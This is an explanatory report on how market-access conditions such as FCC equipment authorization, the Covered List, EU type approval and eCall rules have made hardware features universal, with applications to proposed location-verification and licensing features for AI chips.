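# How market-access conditions made hardware mandates uniform across manufacturers

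## Why does a hardware requirement need a condition on market access?

A hardware mandate requires every device of a given kind to contain a certain feature. Governments impose most mandates, though private bodies do too. American television sets had to have UHF tuners, cars had to have seat belts, and DVD players had to have copy protection. Rival firms made these products, and many would have saved money by leaving the feature out. Nearly all included it anyway, largely because they would otherwise have had trouble getting their products to customers.

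Such a barrier is called a market-access condition, a requirement a maker must meet before it can sell or import a product, or before buyers can register the product, connect it to a network or use it with a service they need. These conditions vary widely in how many makers they reach and who pays for them. The differences now matter for AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed that these chips carry features for checking where they are and how their owners use them, but several competing firms in more than one country design the chips.

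### The maker who refuses

Suppose several firms sell similar devices for $300, and a new feature adds $25 to the cost of each one. Suppose also that the feature mostly benefits someone other than the buyer, perhaps by reducing interference with a neighbour's radio or helping the police trace stolen goods. A firm that includes the feature and passes on the full cost charges $325. A rival that leaves it out can still charge $300, about 8 percent less. If the devices are otherwise much the same, many buyers will choose the cheaper one.

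The firm that complied could instead hold its price at $300 and absorb the cost. But if it used to earn $30 on each device, it now earns $5, while the rival still earns $30 and can cut its price further. Either way, the complying firm does better by dropping the feature too. The remaining firms then face two cheaper competitors instead of one. The feature may disappear from the market even if every firm would have been content to include it as long as the others did.

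A mandate that binds every manufacturer removes this pressure, because every device costs $25 more to make and no firm falls behind its rivals by complying. Firms that have paid for the feature also have a reason to report those that haven't. But if a manufacturer that refuses to comply can still reach buyers, the mandate may be worse than no mandate for the firms that obey it, since they bear the added cost and lose customers to the one that refused.

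The example depends on what buyers think of the feature. If they value it at more than $25, a maker who omits it loses sales, and there is little need for a mandate. If they dislike it, a maker who omits it gains more than the cost saving. Some buyers would pay extra for a device without a tracker, so a maker who refuses to fit one has an advantage even if the tracker costs nothing to add.

### The parts of a condition

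A market-access condition has an obligated party, the firm or person that must comply; a control point, the step at which someone checks compliance; a test used at that step; and a penalty for failing or avoiding the test. If customs officers enforce the rule about the $25 feature, the importer is the obligated party and the port is the control point. The test might involve checking a certificate or opening a sample device. The penalty might be seizure of the shipment, with or without a fine.

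A market-access condition can fail if suppliers have a way around it. If the duty falls only on firms with factories inside the country, foreign makers will keep selling noncompliant hardware at $300, and the mandate will mainly hurt domestic firms. If small parcels skip inspection at the port, makers that refuse to comply will ship in small parcels. The condition has to be enforced at a point that every supplier passes through, or at least one that is expensive to avoid.

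If the test is weak, a maker can spend much less than $25 on something that only looks compliant. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives an example from the enforcement of US export controls. A 2026 indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle AI chips to China, and that the scheme involved setting out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of the missing machines during an inspection. An inspector who only reads serial numbers could pass such a site. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also test whether the equipment works.

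A firm that leaves out the feature saves $25 per device, or $25 million on a million devices. If the authority catches one such firm in five, the fine has to exceed $125 million to make leaving it out unprofitable on average. Exclusion from the market is often a stronger deterrent, because a maker that cannot get its finished devices past the control point has spent $270 on each of them and has nobody to sell them to.

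Lawmakers and private bodies have attached conditions at many stages of a product's life, and each stage has its own typical gaps.

| Where the condition attaches | What a maker or owner cannot do without complying | What tends to get past |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacture | Build the device in the country | Devices from factories abroad |
| Import | Bring the device across the border | Domestic products; smuggled or misdeclared goods |
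| Sale | Offer the device to buyers | Devices that a firm builds for its own use |
| Registration | Put the device into lawful service, as with a car | Alterations after registration |
| Network connection | Connect to a telephone or data network | Devices that work offline or on private networks |
| Access to content or software | Obtain decryption keys, applications or updates | Devices that do without them, or use stolen keys |
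| Use | Operate the device lawfully | Users whom nobody inspects |

Factories and importers are few compared with users, so checking them is cheaper, but usually covers only new products. Conditions further down the table, on connection or use, can also reach the installed stock, the devices already in service when the mandate begins. But they require someone to deal with many more people, unless a network or a key server can do the checking automatically.

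### Four questions about any precedent

It helps to ask four questions about every mandate: who must pass the check, what is checked, which devices escape it, and who pays. A rule about "every device" binds only the firms that come to the control point, so it may apply much more narrowly than its wording suggests. The check itself may be a laboratory measurement or just a signature on a form. Devices escape through lawful exemptions, because they are already in use, or through evasion, and in some cases the lawful gaps are larger. The cost may fall on makers, buyers or taxpayers, and a condition can make a feature universal while putting most of the cost on people who get little from it.

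A mandate can put a feature in every new device and still have little effect, because most tests establish only that the feature is present, and owners may never use it. A seat belt doesn't protect a driver who leaves it unfastened, and a parental-control chip blocks no programs until the television's owner sets it.

Checks at a factory or a border happen once, before the owner has made any choice about the feature. To establish that the feature is in use, someone has to check again later, or the device has to stop working when the feature is off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for AI chips that could work in the second way. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the chip and a "guarantee processor", which could block the chip from operating unless the owner installed a firmware update at regular intervals, such as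 every three months. Each update would in effect be a new control point.

### AI chips, their vendors and the proposed features

AI chips come from firms with quite different businesses. Merchant vendors such as Nvidia and AMD sell their chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), to others. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers; Google's are called TPUs, and Amazon's main line is Trainium. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs, and that Meta and Microsoft have much smaller chip programs. In China, Huawei and Cambricon design AI chips, and Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's to Chinese customers because it lacks evidence of significant sales elsewhere. These categories may blur, since Epoch AI reports that Broadcom plans to start selling TPUs to outside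 customers, including the AI developer Anthropic.

The best-developed proposal is location verification, a check that a chip is where its owner says it is. Inspectors can do this in person, or a server can do it by timing signals. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key unique to it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometers per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometers away (300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2). Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could distort the result by routing traffic indirectly, or by using unusually fast private connections to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Signal timing also can't locate a chip in a crate, because the chip needs power and a network connection to reply.

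Such location checks depend on attestation, in which a chip uses its built-in key to sign a statement of its identity. More ambitious versions would attest to the work a chip has done, such as how much computation went into training a model. Other proposals would limit how chips are used. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe "offline licensing", under which a chip performs operations only while it holds a valid license. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates software-based location checks as near-term but finds that workload attestation and hardware-enforced licensing still need research and development. For on-chip metering, which counts a chip's operations, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough chips in service would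 have it.

Nvidia already offers a location check, which shows that a feature can exist without being widely used. According to Ansari, the company's H100 chip contains security hardware that could support location attestation. But in 2025 Nvidia presented its fleet-monitoring software as an optional service. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, relies on a program that runs on the operator's own servers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning cloud companies that rent out GPU capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the wider compliance program has been described as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. At the time of the announcement, the tool covered just over 100,000 GPUs. That coverage is still small, since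 O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a single leading developer using more than 100,000 H100s to train its models.

Even if all of Nvidia's customers used the tool, it would not cover other vendors' chips, such as Google's TPUs and Huawei's chips. A cloud company that objects to the tool can buy from AMD instead. A legal condition that applied only to sales would also not cover chips that Google designs for itself and never sells. This is again the problem of a manufacturer that refuses to add a feature, although I would not expect the feature's price to be the main issue here.

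Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of delay-based checks at under $1 million for firmware development, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers, which is very little for a major chip maker. It could lose more in sales if customers distrust its chips. The Decoder reported that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its products contain backdoors that would give the United States access. Nvidia denies that they do, but a vendor whose chips have no location check could win over worried customers without cutting its price.

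*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise identifies adoption by chip makers, rather than technical feasibility, as the main limit on governance through hardware. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) offers some support for this in the case of location checks. Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could implement the tracking measures in the Chip Security Act, a pending US bill on exported chips, while the company's industry association was calling the measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The claim is less convincing for usage limits, which Ansari says still need engineering work.

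A mandate might reach most vendors, partly because very few factories can make the most advanced chips. Ansari names TSMC as the dominant manufacturer, with Samsung and Intel as the only others, and warns that China's investment in its own industry may reduce this concentration before the more demanding features are ready. Governments can also refuse to comply. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that even under an international agreement, a state able to produce its own chips could gradually leave by going back to making chips without the feature.

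## How does equipment authorization exclude non-compliant devices?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates radio, television and telephone networks in the United States. Nearly every electronic device must pass the FCC's equipment authorization procedure before anyone can import or sell it. The procedure exists mainly to stop devices from interfering with one another's signals, but the FCC has also used it to keep out particular suppliers' products. Closely related rules required televisions to include digital tuners.

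### How a device gets authorized

Before 1968, the FCC could act only against people who used an interfering device, many of whom had bought it believing it was legal. The FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which reviews this history to defend new rules, quotes a Senate report that called the problem of enforcing the law this way "tremendous". Congress then made suppliers responsible too. Section 302a of title 47 of the U.S. Code lets the FCC make rules about interference and bars anyone from making, importing, selling, offering for sale, shipping or using a device that breaks them.

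A maker can't avoid this law by moving its factory abroad, because the importer would then be breaking it. The law has narrow exceptions for carriers that only transport devices, goods made solely for export, devices for the US government, and equipment that an electric utility builds for its own use. Since Congress exempted utilities, it presumably meant the law to cover other firms that build equipment for themselves. A ban on sales alone would miss those firms.

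Equipment authorization has two main routes. A device that transmits on purpose, such as a phone or a Wi-Fi router, generally needs certification, in which a laboratory tests a sample and a private body approved by the FCC reviews the results and issues a grant. Many devices that emit radio energy only as a by-product, such as desktop computers, can use a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity instead. The supplier arranges the tests, keeps the records and declares that the product complies, without filing anything with the FCC.

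Each certified device carries an FCC ID, a code that identifies the device and the party responsible for it. Anyone can look up the code in a public database, and nobody may put an FCC ID on a product for sale without a grant of certification. Suppliers' declarations have no such database, so outsiders can't easily check them. In July 2026 the FCC asked for comments on whether suppliers should have to register the products covered by these declarations too.

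The FCC's rules forbid anyone to market a device that lacks authorization. Marketing includes selling, leasing and advertising a device, as well as importing or shipping it for sale. A shop that sells an unauthorized phone breaks the rule even if it didn't know the phone was unauthorized, because the rule doesn't require intent.

A manufacturer probably worries less about fines than about importers and shops refusing to handle its product. If a company holds no FCC authorization, the Commission must send it a citation and give it a chance to stop before proposing a fine. In July 2026 the Commission proposed fines against eight companies for allegedly failing to answer its letters about whether they had tried to market restricted devices. The fines totaled about $200,000, according to Law360's *FCC Floats $200K In Fines Over 'Covered List' Probes*. Penalties for illegal sales could be larger.

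Congress has also used authorization to keep a capability out of devices. In 1992 it told the FCC to deny authorization to scanning receivers, radios that search across many frequencies, if they could pick up cellular calls or if a user could readily alter them to do so. A year after the new rules took effect, the law also banned making such receivers in the United States or importing them for use there. The ban covered models the FCC had already approved, which denying authorization to new models would not have stopped.

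### The digital tuner mandate

The FCC needed a separate statute to require a feature in every television. In the early 1960s, most American sets could receive only the VHF channels, numbered 2 to 13. Few stations broadcast on the UHF channels, 14 to 69, so viewers had little reason to pay for a UHF tuner, and broadcasters avoided those channels because few people could receive them. The All-Channel Receiver Act of 1962 gave the FCC power to require that televisions "be capable of adequately receiving all frequencies" assigned to television broadcasting. This power is now in section 303(s) of title 47 of the U.S. Code.

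The same act set the market-access condition in section 330. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition against shipment of certain television receivers* bars anyone from importing a television, or shipping one in interstate commerce, for sale to the public unless it complies with the FCC's rules under section 303(s). This ban is narrower than section 302a because it doesn't mention manufacture or use. Congress extended section 330 to caption decoders in 1990 and to parental-control chips in 1996. For caption decoders, the ban now also covers manufacture and assembly.

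Forty years after the UHF law, the FCC applied it to digital television. Congress wanted stations to end analog broadcasts by the end of 2006, which would free spectrum for other uses, but it required the FCC to grant extensions in any market where 15 percent or more of households with television couldn't receive digital programs. As Judge John Roberts explained in *Consumer Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2003), the Commission at first expected consumer demand to put digital tuners into homes. In 2001, Americans bought only about 200,000 of them, enough for 0.2 percent of the 105 million U.S. television households. Broadcasters were waiting for more viewers before offering the attractive digital programs that would persuade people to buy tuners.

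In August 2002 the FCC ordered manufacturers to put a digital tuner in every new television with a screen of 13 inches or more, and in video recorders and DVD players that receive broadcasts. It phased in the requirement by screen size. In 2005 it brought some deadlines forward by four months and extended the requirement to the smallest sets, according to the Federal Register.

| New equipment | Deadline in the 2002 order | Deadline after the 2005 changes |
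| --- | --- | --- |
| Televisions of 36 inches or more | Half by July 1, 2004; all by July 1, 2005 | Unchanged |
| Televisions of 25 to 36 inches | Half by July 1, 2005; all by July 1, 2006 | All by March 1, 2006 |
| Televisions of 13 to 24 inches | All by July 1, 2007 | All by March 1, 2007 |
| Televisions under 13 inches | No requirement | All by March 1, 2007 |
| Video recorders and other devices that receive broadcasts | All by July 1, 2007 | All by March 1, 2007 |

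Makers and broadcasters expected a tuner to add between $169 and $250 to the price of a set at first. The FCC probably started with large sets because this would raise their prices by a smaller percentage.

At the 50 percent stage, each firm had to fit tuners in half of its sets of a given size, so shops could still offer similar sets without tuners. Manufacturers and retailers complained about this stage for mid-size televisions. The FCC kept the stage but shortened it by moving up the date for full compliance. This episode is consistent with the problem of a rival leaving a feature out.

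The Commission had wanted a deadline of December 31, 2006 or earlier for smaller sets, but concluded that most manufacturers couldn't meet it. It feared that if it pushed them too fast, some might sell poor products, stop making small televisions, or remove the ability to receive broadcasts.

A maker could legally remove the tuner and sell the screen as a monitor, because the mandate covered only devices that could receive broadcast television. A phone that played television programs over a cellular network didn't need a digital tuner either, unless it could also receive broadcast channels.

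The Consumer Electronics Association asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn the order. It argued that Congress had passed the 1962 law to deal with UHF and that the FCC couldn't use it for anything else. Roberts rejected this argument in October 2003. Although Congress had been thinking about UHF, it had written a law about all television frequencies, and the association conceded that the wording appeared to cover digital tuners. The court also relied on a doctrine of deferring to agencies when a statute is unclear. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, but the ruling might well have been the same without it because the judges thought the text was plain.

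The association also argued that the order was unreasonable because shops already sold 23 models of television with a digital tuner and 17 set-top tuners, so there was no shortage to fix. The court replied that the public was reluctant to buy them. The association added that 85 percent of households had cable or satellite service, and many of these would pay for a tuner they would never use. Roberts accepted that some would, but held that a power to require a feature in every set necessarily includes making some people pay for things they don't want. He added that larger production runs would lower the price of tuners for everyone, and that cable subscribers who objected could buy a monitor. The court called the FCC's work on costs "hardly a model of thorough consideration" but let the estimates stand.

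Although the Commission controls access to the market, it can require a receiver feature only if a statute covers that feature. In 1980 the same court struck down a requirement for enhanced UHF reception because the act covers only "adequately" receiving signals. In 2005 it struck down the Commission's "broadcast flag" rule, which would have required digital receivers to restrict the redistribution of programs that carried a marker. The court held that the Commission had no authority over what a receiver does after it receives a broadcast.

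### Excluding suppliers

Since 2022 the FCC has also refused to authorize some devices because of who made them. It publishes the Covered List, which names equipment and services that Congress or certain national security bodies have judged to pose an unacceptable risk. The FCC can't add to this list on its own. In 2021 Congress told the FCC to stop authorizing listed equipment, and the agency adopted rules to do so in November 2022.

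The 2022 rules covered all telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and some equipment from three other Chinese companies, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. Every applicant for certification must now attest that its equipment isn't covered, state whether the applicant itself is on the list, and name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. Listed companies can't use the supplier's declaration.

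Laboratory tests of a device's emissions can't show who controls the company that made it, so the FCC depends heavily on what applicants tell it. If an applicant lied about whether its equipment was covered, the FCC can use a faster procedure to revoke the authorization.

For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, the ban applied to certain uses, such as public safety and the surveillance of critical infrastructure. Each company could still sell its products for other uses if the FCC approved its plan for keeping them out of the banned ones. Hikvision and Dahua challenged the rules in the D.C. Circuit. According to the FCC, the court in 2024 objected only to the definition of critical infrastructure, which covered anything "connected to" 16 broad sectors of the economy. The judges found it implausible that every system connected to food and agriculture, for example, was critical to national security.

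This partial victory did little for the companies. The FCC would not approve any plan until it adopted a new definition, which it didn't do until July 2026. In the meantime, a ban on certain uses kept all their new cameras and telecommunications equipment from being authorized.

In December 2025 the FCC began to list products by where they were made. After a national security finding by an interagency body, it added all foreign-made drones and critical drone components. It added foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026 and certain power inverters and robots in July. A router made in Germany would be subject to the same rule as one made in China, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes the policy as widely understood to target Chinese production.

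The FCC soon had to make exceptions to these broad entries. In January 2026 it exempted drones on a list of models cleared by the Pentagon, and drones that count as domestic products under federal purchasing rules. It first set the exemptions to last a year, then extended them to January 2028. In August it narrowed the entry on inverters to exclude those that can't connect to the public grid. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Department of War considered their risk "limited to local impacts".

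Makers can also ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for conditional approval of particular products. By late April, Netgear, Adtran, Amazon and its subsidiary Eero had such approvals for some routers. *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 review by the law firm Wiley, reports that applicants must commit to a plan for moving production of the device to the United States. The government is in effect granting market access in return for a commitment to move production, and a firm can get approval without changing how the device works.

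### Older models and devices in use

When the FCC stops authorizing a company's equipment, the company can still sell its older models. After November 2022, importers kept bringing in cameras and other listed equipment that the Commission had authorized earlier. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, told the FCC that this equipment was often "functionally identical" to the banned products.

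In October 2025 the Commission created a procedure for stopping imports and sales of older equipment without revoking its authorization, and it first used the procedure in June 2026. The FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026) applies to equipment that went on the list in 2024 or earlier. The gap had lasted more than three and a half years. For equipment restricted only in certain uses, such as Hikvision's cameras, the ban covered only those uses. The Commission also suspended the part about critical infrastructure until it adopted a new definition.

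Some of the objections came from small dealers. One security contractor reported $28,000 worth of Hikvision stock and said the brand accounted for all of its revenue. Another commenter held $500,000 worth. The FCC nevertheless set the ban to start 10 days after publication in the Federal Register, because it feared sellers would use a longer delay to flood the market. It also refused to exempt spare parts. Hikvision had already challenged the October 2025 procedure in court, and the case was still pending when the FCC announced the ban.

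The ban did not cover the drones and routers that the FCC had listed since December 2025. Importers can therefore keep selling foreign-made models that were authorized before their category was listed, but a new version can't be authorized without an exemption. This could keep an old design on sale after its maker has developed a safer one.

Devices already in use stayed lawful, and owners can keep using any device they bought legally that still has an authorization. Section 302a gives the Commission power over use, so it could have tried to restrict the use of these devices too.

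Leaving these devices in service created a problem with updates. The FCC regulates changes to authorized equipment, including some software changes, and its October 2025 rules barred any such change to covered equipment. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that, read literally, those rules would have blocked even security patches for older inverters and robots once their categories were added to the list. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, had warned the FCC that users could lose important safety updates.

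The FCC waived the rule for drones in January 2026 and for routers in March. In May it extended both waivers to January 1, 2029, and Pillsbury reports that it also widened them to cover certain more substantial changes. Without the waivers, many routers in American homes would have gone unpatched.

Hardware changes also needed waivers, since a router maker that runs out of a part and substitutes another has changed an authorized device. Starting in May 2026, the FCC granted one-year waivers for limited substitutions in consumer routers, citing unavoidable shortages and the need to avoid disrupting broadband service. Petitioners included AT&T, the manufacturer Sercomm and NCTA, a trade association for cable and internet companies. *Covered List Roundup* reports the first such waiver for a robot in October. These decisions give officials much more discretion over individual firms than they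 had under the tuner mandate, which set common deadlines.

### Components and online sales

A listed company could still get its chips into the United States inside another firm's product. The FCC partly closed this route in October 2025, when it stopped authorizing devices that contained a listed company's modular transmitter, a self-contained radio unit. In July 2026 it extended the rule to "logic-bearing hardware components". If a device contains one of these components from a listed company, the FCC now refuses to authorize it whenever it would refuse the same kind of device from that company. The FCC can therefore refuse a camera that contains a Huawei chip even if another firm designed and assembled the camera.

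Several industry groups objected that "logic-bearing" was too vague. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, said companies would not be able to tell which equipment the rule covered. Garmin, which makes navigation devices, asked for bright-line rules identifying the components.

The FCC adopted a definition of logic-bearing components, based largely on its existing definition of a "digital device", rather than listing them one by one. A component is logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and generates and uses timing signals at more than 9,000 cycles per second, or if it generates and uses radio-frequency energy to process data. A battery management system or the circuit board that controls a motor probably meets this definition, but a plain battery cell or a bare motor does not. The FCC's engineering office can answer questions about other cases.

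This reasonably answers the charge of vagueness by drawing a fairly clear line, but the line covers almost every digital chip, since modern processors run at billions of cycles per second. CTIA had also complained that many such components have nothing to do with routing users' data. The Commission replied that a compromised chip could still disrupt communications, or lie dormant for years before someone activated it.

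Finding out who produced each chip may be the harder task for manufacturers. The rule also covers subsidiaries and affiliates of listed companies, and *Covered List Roundup* notes that no central list of the affected companies exists. Opponents said tracing every component would be unworkable. The FCC answered that many firms already keep a hardware bill of materials, a record of the components in a product. It expected few of them to need a redesign but acknowledged it didn't yet know which ones would.

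The rule took effect on October 13, 2026. Nine days later the Commission used it for the first time, against a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter. Both contained chips from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of Huawei, as Smalley reported in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (2026).

The rule doesn't apply to software or firmware, to devices the FCC had already authorized, or to applications that were pending when it took effect. It also doesn't cover components from every company controlled by a foreign adversary, because the FCC found little support in the record for going that far. One commenter, Chris McGuire, wanted the FCC to list all the chip makers that Congress had barred from federal procurement in a 2022 law. The FCC replied that it had no power to add them.

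The July order also covered online marketplaces, because about 70 percent of consumer electronics sales now take place online. A website that lists a device and also stores it, processes the order or handles the billing now counts as marketing it under the rules, even if another company owns the goods. Retail groups said their members couldn't check millions of products. The Commission pointed out that the groups themselves had reported that marketplaces removed about three million illegal listings in six months under a voluntary program.

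Starting in 2027, marketplaces will have to display the FCC IDs of certified devices. The FCC estimated a one-time cost of about $191,000 per platform, or $287 million if 1,500 platforms have to comply. It exempted used devices, small sellers and existing listings that nobody edits. The exemption for used devices alone could be large, since eBay said used and refurbished goods make up 40 percent of its sales.

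A marketplace that sells or handles a device itself must show its correct ID. If a third-party seller ships directly to the buyer, the marketplace only has to take reasonable steps to confirm that the ID exists and have the seller certify that it is accurate. A dishonest seller could copy a valid ID from another product, and the marketplace would still have met the display requirement.

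## How does type approval bind every carmaker, and how does self-certification compare?

The European Union uses type approval for cars, so a national authority must certify a design before anyone can sell cars built to it. The United States uses self-certification for vehicle safety. A carmaker declares that its cars comply, and the regulator checks some of them later, as the FCC does with suppliers' declarations. Both systems apply to foreign and domestic makers, but they differ in who tests a car before it goes on sale and in what happens when its owner registers it.

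### From design to license plate

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) sets out the type-approval procedure for cars, vans, trucks, buses and trailers. A carmaker chooses one member state and applies to its approval authority. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The application describes the design in detail, and the authority can demand access to the car's software.

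A technical service, a testing body designated by the authority, then tests vehicles that represent the design. The regulation lets a manufacturer act as its own technical service for certain requirements, and computer simulations can replace some physical tests. Before granting the approval, the authority must check that the manufacturer has arrangements for building every car to the approved design. All the other member states must then accept the approval unless they find a serious risk or a breach of the rules.

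Carmakers choose where to apply and pay their fees there, so they might look for a lenient authority. The regulation allows only one application for each type, and a company that has been refused can't submit the same design in another country. If another country finds that an approval breaks the rules, it must refuse to recognize the approval, and the Commission decides the matter if the approving country objects. These provisions make it hard to get around a refusal, but a company can still apply first to the most lenient authority.

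The carmaker issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, declaring that the car matches the approved design. Since July 5, 2026, makers have had to supply these certificates as electronic data that registration authorities throughout the EU can read. Without a valid certificate, nobody may sell, register or put into service a new car that requires type approval. Although the authority approves the design, the system includes a large element of self-certification, because the maker vouches for each car and the registration office checks the maker's document without inspecting the vehicle.

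Registration is hard to avoid because a car is of little use without access to public roads, where police can easily spot a missing or false plate. The requirement applies wherever the car was built and whichever dealer sold it, and even a company that builds cars only for its own staff has to register them. By contrast, a company can usually run AI chips in its own building without registering them.

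The regulation doesn't cover vehicles built only for the armed forces, and type approval is optional for some vehicles designed for quarries, ports and airports. Manufacturers can also build vehicles in small series under a reduced set of requirements, up to an annual limit.

### eCall and the older designs

The EU used this procedure to require eCall, a system that automatically dials the emergency number 112 after a serious crash and sends the car's location. The Commission had first tried voluntary agreements. In 2011 only about 0.7 percent of the EU's cars had an automatic emergency call system, although the Commission expected such a system to cost well under €100 per car.

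Lawmakers then made eCall a condition of type approval. From March 31, 2018, authorities could approve a new type of car or van only if it had the system. A technical service had to confirm that it worked after a crash test. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/758* (2015) let makers keep building and selling types approved before that date without adding eCall.

The rule required every carmaker to include eCall in new designs, but it also gave them a reason to keep old designs in production. Under EU rules, a maker can change an approved car and have the existing approval amended, as long as the changes don't amount to a new type. A model might therefore get a new bumper and a different engine while keeping its exemption from eCall.

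The approval tests also cover privacy. An eCall system must not allow anyone to track the car during normal driving. According to IGARR's *EU* (2025), a summary by an automotive regulation institute, the Commission's latest amendment defines how the system should behave after a call, so that testers can verify this more clearly.

### One date or two

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 closed the gap for older designs by setting one date for new types and a later one for all new vehicles. Features such as intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit, became mandatory for new types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024. For emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, the dates were July 2024 and July 2026.

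From the second date, the old certificates of conformity are no longer enough to register a car. A carmaker has to add the feature and update its approval, or stop selling the model. It can ask member states to accept a limited number of leftover cars for a limited time, which is 12 months for cars built in one stage, but it must give technical or economic reasons.

Suppose people buy 10 million cars a year, each design stays in production for seven years, and makers replace their designs at an even rate. Without the second date, the rule would apply only to new types, and the share of new cars without the feature would fall steadily from 100 percent to zero over seven years. On average, half of the 70 million cars sold in that period, or 35 million, would lack it.

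If the second date is two years after the first, the share of new cars sold without the feature falls to five-sevenths, about 71 percent, by the time the remaining old designs have to comply. The share averages about 86 percent over those two years, so roughly 17 million cars are sold without the feature. The table also assumes that every car stays on the road for 15 years.

| Rule | New cars with the feature just after two years | Cars sold without it after the first date | Time until every car on the road has it |
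| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New types only | 29 percent | 35 million | 22 years |
| New types, then all new cars two years later | 100 percent | About 17 million | 17 years |
| All new cars at once | 100 percent | None | 15 years |

The second date halves the number of cars sold without the feature, but cuts the time until every car on the road has it by less than a quarter, because old cars last so long. The new-types rule would probably do worse in practice than in this example, since companies with popular old models would have a reason to keep selling them. Applying the rule to all new cars at once looks best in the table, but it would force makers to re-engineer every model by the same day. They would need more notice, which could delay the start of the mandate.

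The EU is again using two dates for Euro 7, its new vehicle emissions limits. ERTICO's *Final countdown for Euro 6* gives the first as November 29, 2026. For cars and vans, the limits apply to new types from that date and to all new vehicles a year later.

### Replacing eCall before the old networks close

The first eCall systems depend on 2G and 3G mobile networks, which operators plan to phase out between 2025 and 2030. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1180* (2024) therefore requires systems that work over 4G and 5G. Since January 1, 2026, authorities have had to refuse new approvals and extensions of existing ones for vehicles that don't comply. From January 1, 2027, the certificates of new cars without the newer system will no longer be valid for registration.

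A Commission document sent to the Austrian Parliament said both dates were essential to stop carmakers from selling cars whose eCall would fail soon after registration. The change also depends on the emergency call centers. Existing centers have had to support calls over the newer networks since the start of 2026, according to 3G4G (2026), a telecommunications blog.

The 2027 date for the newer eCall applies only to cars approved after March 31, 2018 under the eCall rules. A new car built to an older design that never had to include eCall would still be exempt. There are probably few such models left, since the design would be almost nine years old and would have had to meet the General Safety Regulation in the meantime. Some news reports describe the requirement too broadly. Particle News' *EU sets July 2026 start for broader car safety tech mandates*, for example, says that the newer eCall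 will be mandatory for all new registrations.

The Commission revised the technical standards in 2025 but kept both dates. According to the UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation/Documents* (2025), the revision entered into force on November 17, 2025. It creates this timetable:

| Date | What changes |
| --- | --- |
| January 1, 2026 | New types must have eCall that works over 4G or 5G |
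| January 1, 2027 | New types must meet the 2024 versions of the standards; new cars approved after March 2018 must meet either the 2024 versions or the earlier 4G and 5G specifications |
| January 1, 2028 | New cars approved after March 2018 must meet the 2024 versions; new types must allow inspectors to check eCall during periodic roadworthiness tests |

The European Commission's *Delegierte Verordnung (EU) .../... der Kommission vom 23.7.2025* (2025), the German text of this revision, also makes it cheaper to update older designs. For approvals granted before 2027, a technical service can waive the full crash test if the maker has changed only the communications component. The test is still necessary if the change affects other parts of the eCall system.

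These dates don't help cars already on the road. A car sold in 2019 with a 2G or 3G system passed its approval and registration checks, but it will lose eCall when the last suitable network closes unless someone upgrades it. The 2028 inspection requirement could help with a different problem, systems that break as cars age. EU law requires periodic inspections of each car, usually starting when it is four years old. But the 2028 requirement applies only to new types, so it will take years to cover most of the cars in use.

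### Self-certification in the United States

American safety law has no approval stage. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which Congress created in 1970, issues safety standards, and carmakers certify on a label attached to each vehicle that it meets them. It's illegal to make, sell or import a new vehicle that doesn't comply, but a company doesn't need to show NHTSA its test results before it starts selling.

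NHTSA buys some vehicles from dealers each year and tests them. If a model fails, the maker generally has to recall it and fix it for free. Congress also allowed fines of up to $21,000 per violation, capped at $105 million for a related series of violations, and both limits rise with inflation. For a million noncompliant vehicles, the original cap works out to $105 each. A recall could easily cost more, and its cost grows with the number of vehicles.

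Self-certification can still make a feature universal. NHTSA required rear-view cameras in 10 percent of each maker's new light vehicles from May 2016, 40 percent from May 2017 and all of them from May 2018, with some allowances for small manufacturers. The deadlines went by the date a vehicle was built, so older designs were not exempt. The EU began requiring eCall about a month before the final camera deadline, but only in new types, so its mandate covered fewer of the cars on sale even though it checked designs more strictly.

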